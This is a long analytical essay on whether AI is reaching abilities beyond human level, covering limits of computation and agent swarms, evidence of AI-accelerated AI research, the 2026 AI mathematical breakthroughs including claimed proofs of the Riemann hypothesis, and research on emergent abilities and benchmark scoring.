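Computational hardness is one limit that applies to every mind. Suppose a problem involves 100 yes-or-no choices, and the best method is to try every combination. There are about 10^30 combinations, so a machine that checked a billion billion of them a second would need about 40,000 years. With ten billion times as much computing power, which is ten years of growth at Genewein's estimated rate, it would finish in about two minutes. But if the problem had 133 choices, even the faster machine would need tens of thousands of years.

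Chaotic systems set another limit. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely adds only about 20 days to the forecast. Predicting the weather on a particular day a year ahead would require measurements about 10^55 times more precise, which is physically impossible. Genewein and colleagues add limits from physics, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. They also include limits from logic, such as Gödel's proof that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions undecided.

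These limits all lie above human level. Nerve signals travel at roughly 100 meters a second at best, about a three-millionth of the speed of light. No computer can play Go perfectly, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player without perfect play. Genewein and colleagues point out that hardness results often describe the worst case, while approximate solutions often do well in practice. It is also partly unsettled which problems are hard. Among the AI products of 2026, they list candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that one standard kind of logic problem takes exponentially long in the worst case. They also say it is hard to tell from the known limits whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as curing aging.

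### What large numbers of copies can do

DeepMind argues that very many fast human-level systems would amount to superintelligence, partly because they could do things that human organizations can't. Copies of a model are easy to make and can pool what they learn directly. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that talks to every employee, so the organization needs fewer layers of managers to pass messages along.

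Greater numbers alone often help less than one might expect. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, played an internet game against more than 50,000 people. They had a day for each move, could take advice from several strong young players, and voted on what to play. The crowd played far better than most of its members could have alone, but Kasparov won.

Even when a group can do a job, there is a limit to how much extra members speed it up. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed this out for computers in 1967. If a fraction p of a job can be split evenly among n workers, and the rest has to happen in sequence, the job gets done faster by a factor of

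S(n) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose one agent would take 100 days to do a job, and 90 percent of the work can be split among several agents. Ten agents need 10 days for the sequential part and 9 for the rest, so they finish 5.3 times as fast. A hundred agents need 10.9 days and are 9.2 times as fast. A million agents need 10 days and 8 seconds. No number of agents can be more than ten times as fast as one.

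Faster agents avoid this problem because speed also shortens the sequential part. If each of the million agents also works ten times as fast, the job takes one day, as long as none of it is spent waiting for something slow, such as a chemical reaction.

Amdahl's law describes how quickly a group can finish a job, but not whether the group can do it at all. One way to think about whether it can is to suppose that hard problems come in twenty levels, with a single attempt succeeding one time in 10 at the easiest level, one in 100 at the next, and so on up to one in 10^20. If each agent makes one attempt, having ten times as many agents brings only one more level within reach. A billion agents would reach nine levels, and at the ninth they would need a verifier to pick out the one success among a billion attempts.

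The futurist Ramez Naam reports such diminishing returns in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), a review of experiments with groups of agents. He finds that adding agents helps mainly with speed, while gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless they get much better at dividing those problems up. He admits that he has less data than he would like, and going from groups of about a hundred agents to a billion is a very large extrapolation.

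Naam's argument is strongest for models that stay the same. But if one agent in a billion solves a problem, developers can train the next model on the solution. That model might then solve similar problems once in a thousand attempts, and a billion copies of it could solve harder problems than before. AlphaZero improved through this kind of loop. Here, running many agents would supply the rare first successes that reinforcement learning needs. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, isn't sure how much the limits of swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving steadily.

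### Two large teams of agents

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians proved the list complete in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

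People had done work of this kind before, much more slowly. A team led by Georges Gonthier spent six years on a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification, and finished in 2012. The theorem's original proof takes up 255 pages, so at that rate about 60 such teams could have formalized 15,000 pages in six years. That would be a very large project, but much smaller than the one DeepMind imagines for its 20,000 experts.

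The task also suits a large team unusually well. Once someone has stated a lemma precisely, one agent can prove it while others use it in their own proofs, and Lean checks each piece automatically. Nearly all the work can therefore be done in parallel. People did much of the planning that made this possible. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, and publish the blueprint they gave the agents at the start.

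Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where the agents' work had to depart from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Cureton and colleagues found a problem in a published argument and took a different route. The work also produced one new result in group theory. Experts could presumably have made these repairs once they had found the gaps, so the project is mainly evidence of speed and patience. Results such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 are a better place to look for new mathematical ideas.

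Anthropic's search for new enzymes involved more agents but less work. In September 2026 the company said that about 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists use to edit genes. That is about 20,000 agent-hours, or as many hours as one person works in ten years at a full-time job. As of early October, no one knew what the system does.

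CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports a dispute over whether the finding was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them. If Mestre is right that the findings match, people had already done what the agents did. Even if the finding was new, biologists could have searched the same databases in a matter of years.

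### AI that speeds up AI research

The most important job for such teams may be AI research. Bostrom argued that a system with an advantage only in speed or numbers might still build a successor that is better in kind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's progress from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. It also reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before, which means it grows about eightfold a year instead of a little over threefold.

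Genewein and colleagues distinguish three sources of improvement: better designs, better data and division of labor. AlphaZero, for example, kept a fixed design and improved through data alone. Einstein depended on division of labor, since he could not have developed general relativity if he had had to grow his own food. Genewein and colleagues think improvement could stall without a reliable way to tell whether each new version is better, and they consider finding one an unsolved problem.

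Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, doubts that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself and estimates that it would need to be five to ten times stronger. For example, if a 10 percent improvement in AI sped up research enough to yield a further 1 or 2 percent, and each later gain were the same fraction of the one before, the gains would total about 11 to 12.5 percent before dying out. The loop would sustain itself only if each improvement led to another at least as large.

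Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. On those figures, each doubling of tokens went with about 7 percent more experiments. Counting experiments misses any improvement in how well researchers choose them, but the gap between the two increases is still very large.

Naam's September essay also argued that there were no signs of acceleration, but in November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found some. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on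 well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Much of this evidence comes from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with only the released models, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. This may partly explain why Naam, who used public data, saw no acceleration.

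METR also tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors were probably more important in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration, but readers can't check this because Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

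If progress has really doubled, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Overall progress comes from growth in computing power as well as from better software, so if AI speeds up only the software part, that part has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

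software progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

With the same amount of computing for experiments, two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the labor. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that it would take about ten times the labor. Anthropic's employees informally estimate their own speedup at about twelve times.

She means it is as if researchers got ten days of work done in every calendar day, rather than as if each had nine assistants. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. Amdahl's law helps explain why, since new employees can't shorten the parts of research that have to happen in sequence. By the test of more time or more people, though, this is still only a difference in speed, because the same researchers could have done the same work in ten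 years instead of one.

Her formula assumes that more labor can always make up for a shortage of experiments, though each additional missing experiment takes more labor to replace. Thomas Kwa of METR, in a model that some of his colleagues dispute, considers the case where one kind of work can't replace another. Suppose researchers spend half their time on things other than coding, such as deciding what to try, and code is useless without this work. Then even instant coding can at most double what they produce. The overall speedup therefore depends heavily on whether AI also speeds up the other half.

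METR's result does not directly measure abilities beyond human reach. The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and a model can improve on those twice as fast without doing anything that people could not. The result also does not show that AI can run the research without people. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models.

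The effect on the next generation of models depends on whether the acceleration continues. Cotra says that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that philosophers who predict an intelligence explosion rely on growth assumptions they haven't adequately supported. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to AI development, but that waste and repetition will increase as developers add more agents and computation. Both objections allow for fast progress, but answering them requires evidence that better AI speeds up research more than the remaining problems slow it down. One year of faster growth, measured mostly on tasks with known answers, is not enough to show that.

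## What the mathematical results of 2026 show

In 2026, AI solved many of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Because these problems had no known answers to copy, the results are more direct evidence about abilities beyond human reach than scores on tests with an answer key. They do not settle whether the proofs contain ideas that people could not have had, or whether AI applied known techniques more widely and persistently than anyone had.

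### From the unit distance conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis

Until early 2026, AI mostly helped mathematicians find what other mathematicians had already published. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists problems Paul Erdős posed. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, some only because someone had rediscovered or verified an older solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, AI tools helped change about 100 more to "solved" in the months after October 2025, mainly by searching the literature. In many cases the models combined existing theorems, often in dialogue with a mathematician. In at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input.

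On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, one of the better-known problems on the list. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a square grid, where the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Under the conjecture, for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.001, the number of pairs stays below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. The counterexample gives arrangements that exceed this bound for some fixed exponent above 1. The Washington Post quotes Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, calling it a "spectacular solution". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the paper that a general model, not fine-tuned for mathematics, produced it without human input.

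In August OpenAI published solutions to ten more open problems, which it had found with an internal version of its next model, Astra. Finding all ten took about $2,000 worth of tokens, according to a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, adds that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival proof at the time. They announced a stronger result in November.

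On October 6, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of problems. On October 26, it published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, with a version in Lean. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* dates the discovery to October 18. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

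The Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. It dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers thin out. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a number x, and the hypothesis implies that the error is at most roughly the square root of x. For x = 10^24, that is an error of at most about 10^12 in a count of about 2 × 10^22. Formally, the hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2.

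Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge posted a four-page note and Lean code, but no paper. The code is 17 million lines long, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day, the community that maintains Lean announced its "full confidence" in the proof (quoted in Slashdot, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026).

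### What the October release contained

Reports of the October 6 release give different totals. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the same figures but calls the problems "groups", because one problem often led to several papers. In Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), 40 groups in theoretical computer science contain 73 papers. Williams writes of 706 significant results without saying what counts as one. That figure is much closer to 722 than to 372, so it is probably a later or corrected count of papers.

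OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or about 9 percent. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 (about 234, or about 6 percent of the problems attempted) and special cases for another 27 percent. When Leech and colleagues wrote, 42 percent of the 372 had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

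The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000, excluding failed attempts. OpenAI made almost eleven attempts per published result, so if each failure cost as much as a success, each published result cost about $1,000 to $11,000 in total. That is still less than many universities pay a mathematician in a month or two.

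Persistence may explain much of what a model achieves in three hours, because it can generate a lot of text in that time. Twenty million tokens is about 15 million words. A mathematician who filled 2,000 words of notebook every working day would need 30 years to write that much, and about a year and a half to match the lower estimate. The comparison is crude, since a model's words may represent more or less thought than a person's. By this measure, the typical October result took between a long project's and a whole career's worth of writing, which is well within what people can do.

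OpenAI says that its standard procedure did not produce the most famous result in the release, and Leech and colleagues infer from this that the result took much more than three hours. The result is a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It limits the error in the count of primes up to 10^24 to roughly 10^21. That is far worse than the 10^12 that the full hypothesis would give, but nobody had proved a bound of this type before.

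### A third of the most-discussed problems

A company that chooses its own problems can make its total look impressive, so an outside ranking is a better guide. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before the analysis appeared on December 2, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. On these figures, the pace was at least 70 times the 1992 to 2025 average.

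djbinder finds no evidence that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which need only one object that breaks a rule, so a long search may find one without any deep understanding. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In the October release, the share was also about a fifth (78 of 372). Some counterexamples also need as much theory as a proof. Nobody could refute the unit distance conjecture by trying out arrangements on a computer, because the conjecture concerns what happens as the number of points grows without limit.

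Counting mentions favors problems that have a name and a precise statement. It leaves out the work of deciding which questions to ask and of building theories that make a field easier for later researchers. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, limits his verdict similarly in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), writing that everyone who cared about solving "crisply-stated problems" is now in the same boat. The October release settled a question he had helped pose in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

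### The case that AI recombines what people knew

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports finding his favorite trick in the solutions to two very different October problems. The trick replaces a curved space with a different kind of object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He also found his paper with Sabine Braun, which uses the trick, and Hannah Alpert's extension of that work. He calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says he is stunned.

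Sauer's case supports both sides. The model did not invent the ingredient, which Sauer had already published. But he also repeats a common saying among mathematicians, that each of them has only a few tricks and keeps reusing them. If using an old trick in an unexpected place is not creative, then most human mathematics is not creative either.

Suppose a group of people relied on recombination alone, trying each of 1,000 specialist tricks on all 4,000 problems at a week per attempt. This would take about 83,000 working years, less than half of what DeepMind allows its 20,000 hypothetical experts, so people could have done it if anyone had organized them. But if a solution needs two tricks together, trying every pair would take over 40 million working years. As with scientific concepts, the hard part is then guessing which combinations are promising. A model that guesses well enough could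 do what people can't, even if every trick it used was already in the literature.

The proof of the weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis (RH) also looks partly like recombination. Leech and colleagues say its main contribution was to make two existing methods compatible, although the paper also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes by ruling out other numbers. They quote the verdict "nothing much", with a question mark, on the proof's originality. The number theorist Frank Calegari was more impressed, calling it a strong intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

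### The case for new ideas

The best testimony for new ideas comes from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who spent much of her career trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems whose best solution is too hard to compute, so people settle for an approximation. One such problem is dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. A standard method guarantees about 88 percent of the maximum. The conjecture implies that no efficient method can guarantee more, assuming, as nearly everyone does, that the hardest of these problems have no efficient exact solution.

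The October release included a proof with a Lean certificate. Aaronson published the text messages that his wife, Moshkovitz, sent him that night. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a recursive construction unlike the codes researchers in her field had been using. She called it "alien craziness" and said there is a lot to learn from it.

These were first impressions of a paper that she found almost impossible to read without AI help. She still suspects that a proof exists using a more natural code. If she is right, people might have reached the same theorem by another route, and the strange code would show only that the model makes choices people usually would not. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford made a similar point about an earlier AI result, which he compared, in a remark quoted by Nature, to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of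 "human aesthetics and convention". People could still have played such an opening, even though habit led them to overlook it.

The 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem is another good candidate. The question is whether any algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers, addition and multiplication, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. Leech and colleagues explain that the case of fractions stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions by a formula of the required kind. The model's proof does not use such a definition. It therefore gives up an assumption that had held back earlier work, as one would expect of a transformation of the kind Boden described. But it changed only how mathematicians might attack a single problem, a much smaller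 change than redefining time in physics.

New ideas should also be useful to other people, and at least one of these ideas was. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that a week after the unit distance counterexample, human researchers adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture. This is good evidence that the technique was new to them, since they would otherwise have used it already. They also understood it quickly once they saw it, as Deutsch would predict. We can't tell from this whether they would have found it on their own.

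### What a proof nobody has read can tell us

The Riemann hypothesis ought to be the best test, because mathematicians had said in advance what they thought a proof would take, but a proof doesn't imply a new type of mathematics. In a March 2026 interview that Williams quotes, Terence Tao of UCLA said mathematicians were "pretty sure" that a proof would require either "a new type of mathematics" or a new connection between two previously unconnected areas of mathematics. Even if Tao was right, a new connection would be enough, and joining familiar things in an unfamiliar way is the most modest of Boden's kinds of creativity.

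Alpöge's few comments on the proof fit the second possibility better. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. That seems to require very broad knowledge, but Claude's late suggestion could still have been an idea that no human would have had.

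The Lean code doesn't yet show whether the proof's main ideas are new. Torres lists the four things the community checked: whether the formal statement matches the hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. None of these concerns where an idea came from. The code also doesn't distinguish a great insight from a routine calculation, since both appear as steps that follow from earlier steps. Someone would have to find the few steps that are crucial to the argument, then search the literature to see whether anyone had taken them before. Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years. Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that mathematicians were still trying to make sense of the proof in early December.

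The proof's length is a poor guide to its depth. Alpöge says that written versions came to more than 250,000 pages, which no person could read in a reasonable time. But Axiom's Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups used nearly 3,000 lines for each printed page. At that rate, 17 million lines would correspond to about 6,000 pages of ordinary journal mathematics. This is a rough estimate, because the ratio varies a great deal between fields and authors. It suggests that much of the proof may be known results that Alpöge and Claude had to spell out for the computer. The argument may also be shorter than the classification, which people proved without AI.

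It is also hard to know what people could have done without AI. Suppose a hundred mathematicians had worked full time on the hypothesis since 1859, which is surely more attention than it got. That would be fewer than 17,000 person-years, under a tenth of DeepMind's 200,000, so their failure would not show that a larger effort had to fail. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. If Masullo or anyone else can repair it, the theorem will turn out to have been within human reach, whatever Claude contributed to the other proof.

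Claude also did not work alone. Alpöge had been interested in the problem since he was a student and spent months guiding the model, whereas most of the October results came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore clearer evidence of what a model can do by itself, although the November theorem was far more famous. I can't rule out new ideas from the record as a whole, but breadth and speed explain most of what mathematicians have been able to examine so far.

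### Forecasts that missed

Few people expected any of this so soon. Williams reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Prediction markets also gave the Riemann hypothesis low odds. Tao, who knows both the mathematics and the tools well, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

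One miss on a 10 percent forecast is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because such events should happen one time in ten. But the same institute's experts had also expected too little of AI on long software tasks, and when forecasts keep missing in the same direction, the forecasters are probably underestimating the trend. These misses concern the pace of progress, however. A forecaster who expected the Riemann hypothesis to take another 24 years may have thought that AI lacked some essential ability, or only that it needed more time to acquire the breadth it already seems to have used.

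### The same models at ordinary work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on much more mundane work, freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

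That is a huge improvement in 13 months, but the best agent still fell short of an ordinary freelancer on nearly six projects in ten. In the same announcement, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 percent, although an internal version had solved ten open math problems in August for the price of a laptop. Mathematical brilliance is a much weaker sign of general ability in AI than in people. A person who could solve those problems could easily do most freelance jobs, or at least learn them in a few weeks.

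Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an early 2026 interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt, raised the possibility that AI's abilities would stay uneven even within mathematics. The October release fits this, since the model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture made no progress on about nine tenths of the problems it tried. The gap between AI's performance in mathematics and in other work probably has much to do with verifiers, because no program can reliably check whether a client will like a floor plan.

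Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a more alarming conclusion from the Riemann proof. He calls the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", because people had named it in advance as a sign of danger. Williams counters that the ability may not generalize far beyond mathematics and code, so models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. They could both be partly right. Programming has checkable answers, as mathematics does, and a system that is good enough at it could be dangerous even if it can't plan a wedding.

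A system that proved the Riemann hypothesis could still lack the breadth that DeepMind's definition of ASI requires. It could also fail at a freelancer's animation project and still be qualitatively better than people at number theory. With abilities this uneven, an overall average score would hide both the strength and the weakness. Even a score of 100 percent on the index couldn't settle whether a system is qualitatively beyond human level, because the index gives full marks for work that a human professional has already done.

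## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Forecasters may have failed to predict the mathematical results of 2026 because AI's ability in mathematics appeared abruptly, or because it grew steadily in ways nobody was measuring. If abilities beyond human reach appear abruptly, we can infer little from today's models about what next year's will do. If they grow steadily, a sensitive enough measurement could detect them while models still score zero on ordinary tests.

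### Two meanings of emergence

In physics and biology, a property of a whole is emergent when it can't be seen in any single part. For example, a single water molecule is neither liquid nor frozen. By this standard, nearly everything a language model does is emergent, because no single parameter can translate a sentence. An ability can be emergent in this sense whether it appeared suddenly or gradually as models grew.

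Researchers who study language models usually use "emergent" in a narrower sense. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They adapted the idea from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, but their definition compares large models with small ones instead of a whole with its parts. The definition caught on quickly, and *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of their paper.

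One of their examples is a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Each model received two solved examples and then a new question. The smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right, even as their training computation grew by several factors of ten. The score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations of training. Google's LaMDA showed the same pattern but needed about five times as much training computation. Adding four- or five-digit numbers required GPT-3's full 175 billion parameters.

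Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes two features of the curve that are easy to confuse: it stays flat and then rises sharply, and we can't tell in advance where the rise will come. A sudden change can still be predictable, as when water boils at a known temperature.

Wei and colleagues also describe researchers misreading a failure on the Word in Context test, in which a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size, and its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or training objective. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later passed the test with about eight times as much training computation. Failure at one scale is therefore weak evidence that a method has reached its limit, though some failures surely do reflect limits.

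The effect of a training method can also depend on model size. When researchers fine-tuned LaMDA to follow instructions, models with 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse at new tasks, while the 68-billion-parameter model got better. Researchers who tested only the small models would have had reason to abandon the method. Others soon got a similar effect in smaller models of a different type, so the size at which an ability appears also depends on the model's design, data and training.

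People can already do all of these things. A schoolchild, for example, can add three-digit numbers. Here, emergence means that an ability is new to a model, and it matters for superhuman ability only because it may affect how much warning we get before such ability appears.

### How scoring can make steady progress look sudden

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. An arithmetic test usually gives full marks for a completely correct answer and nothing otherwise. If an answer is ten tokens long, and the model gets each one right with probability p independently of the others, its chance of full marks is

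P(whole answer correct) = p^10

| Chance that each token is right | Average surprise per token | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

A model that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 has improved a great deal, but its score rises only from about zero to 11 percent. The much smaller step from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 55 percentage points. On a test of 100 questions, the model at 0.5 would most likely get none right, and so would score the same as a model that knew nothing.

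When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with measures that change gradually, such as log loss, most of the jumps in ability disappeared. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), the group accepted that some real jumps might exist and encouraged others to look for them inside the models.

Wei and colleagues had already measured the log loss on six tasks with sudden jumps and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were no better than chance. But they thought the scoring did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where errors can't add up over a long answer.

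The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows it growing gradually. I think it should for someone who wants to use the model. A calculator that gets nine digits out of ten right is useless, so a gradual rise in the number of correct digits can still suddenly change what the model can do for people.

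All-or-nothing scoring hides a model's growing ability until late, and hides it for longer when a task has more steps. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps, all of which must be right. At 99 percent accuracy per step, a model would finish it about once in 23,000 tries. At 99.9 percent, it would finish more than a third of the time. Real reasoning is more forgiving, because a model can notice a mistake and go back. But an open problem in mathematics is scored in much this way, since nobody announces that a model got 900 steps into a proof of a famous conjecture. A modest gain in reliability could have helped bring many problems within reach at about the same time in 2026, although nobody has measured how much of the surge it explains.

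### Jumps that survive a change of measure

A model usually gets a multiple-choice question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. If a model gives the correct option 0.3, its answer counts as right when the three wrong options have about 0.23 each, but as wrong when one of them has 0.4. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examines how such scores are computed from the model's probabilities. Forecasting them requires knowing how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, as well as that of the correct one.

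In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested whether better measures would remove the jumps. They saved copies of their models at many points during training and scored them on two broad exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. They measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the right option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). With four options, a model that gives each 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75. If it raises the right option to 0.4 and gives the others 0.2 each, the score improves to 0.48, so the measure can detect even a small shift toward the right answer.

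All three measures stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. Du and colleagues therefore propose defining emergence by loss instead of model size. They call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. A small model trained for longer could then gain the same ability as a large one.

This is good evidence that scoring doesn't explain everything, but it doesn't show what appeared at the threshold. On an exam of this kind, a model must know the answer and also match it to the letter A, B, C or D. A model that had been learning history steadily might show no gain until it learned how to use the letters. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that how a measure relates to mastery of the task matters, as well as whether the measure is continuous.

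Some tasks have a real threshold. A transformer processes its input in a fixed number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, and more lenient scoring would not remove that requirement. Models can often get around such a limit by writing out intermediate steps, which lets them go through their layers again for every token. This may be one reason written reasoning helps so much.

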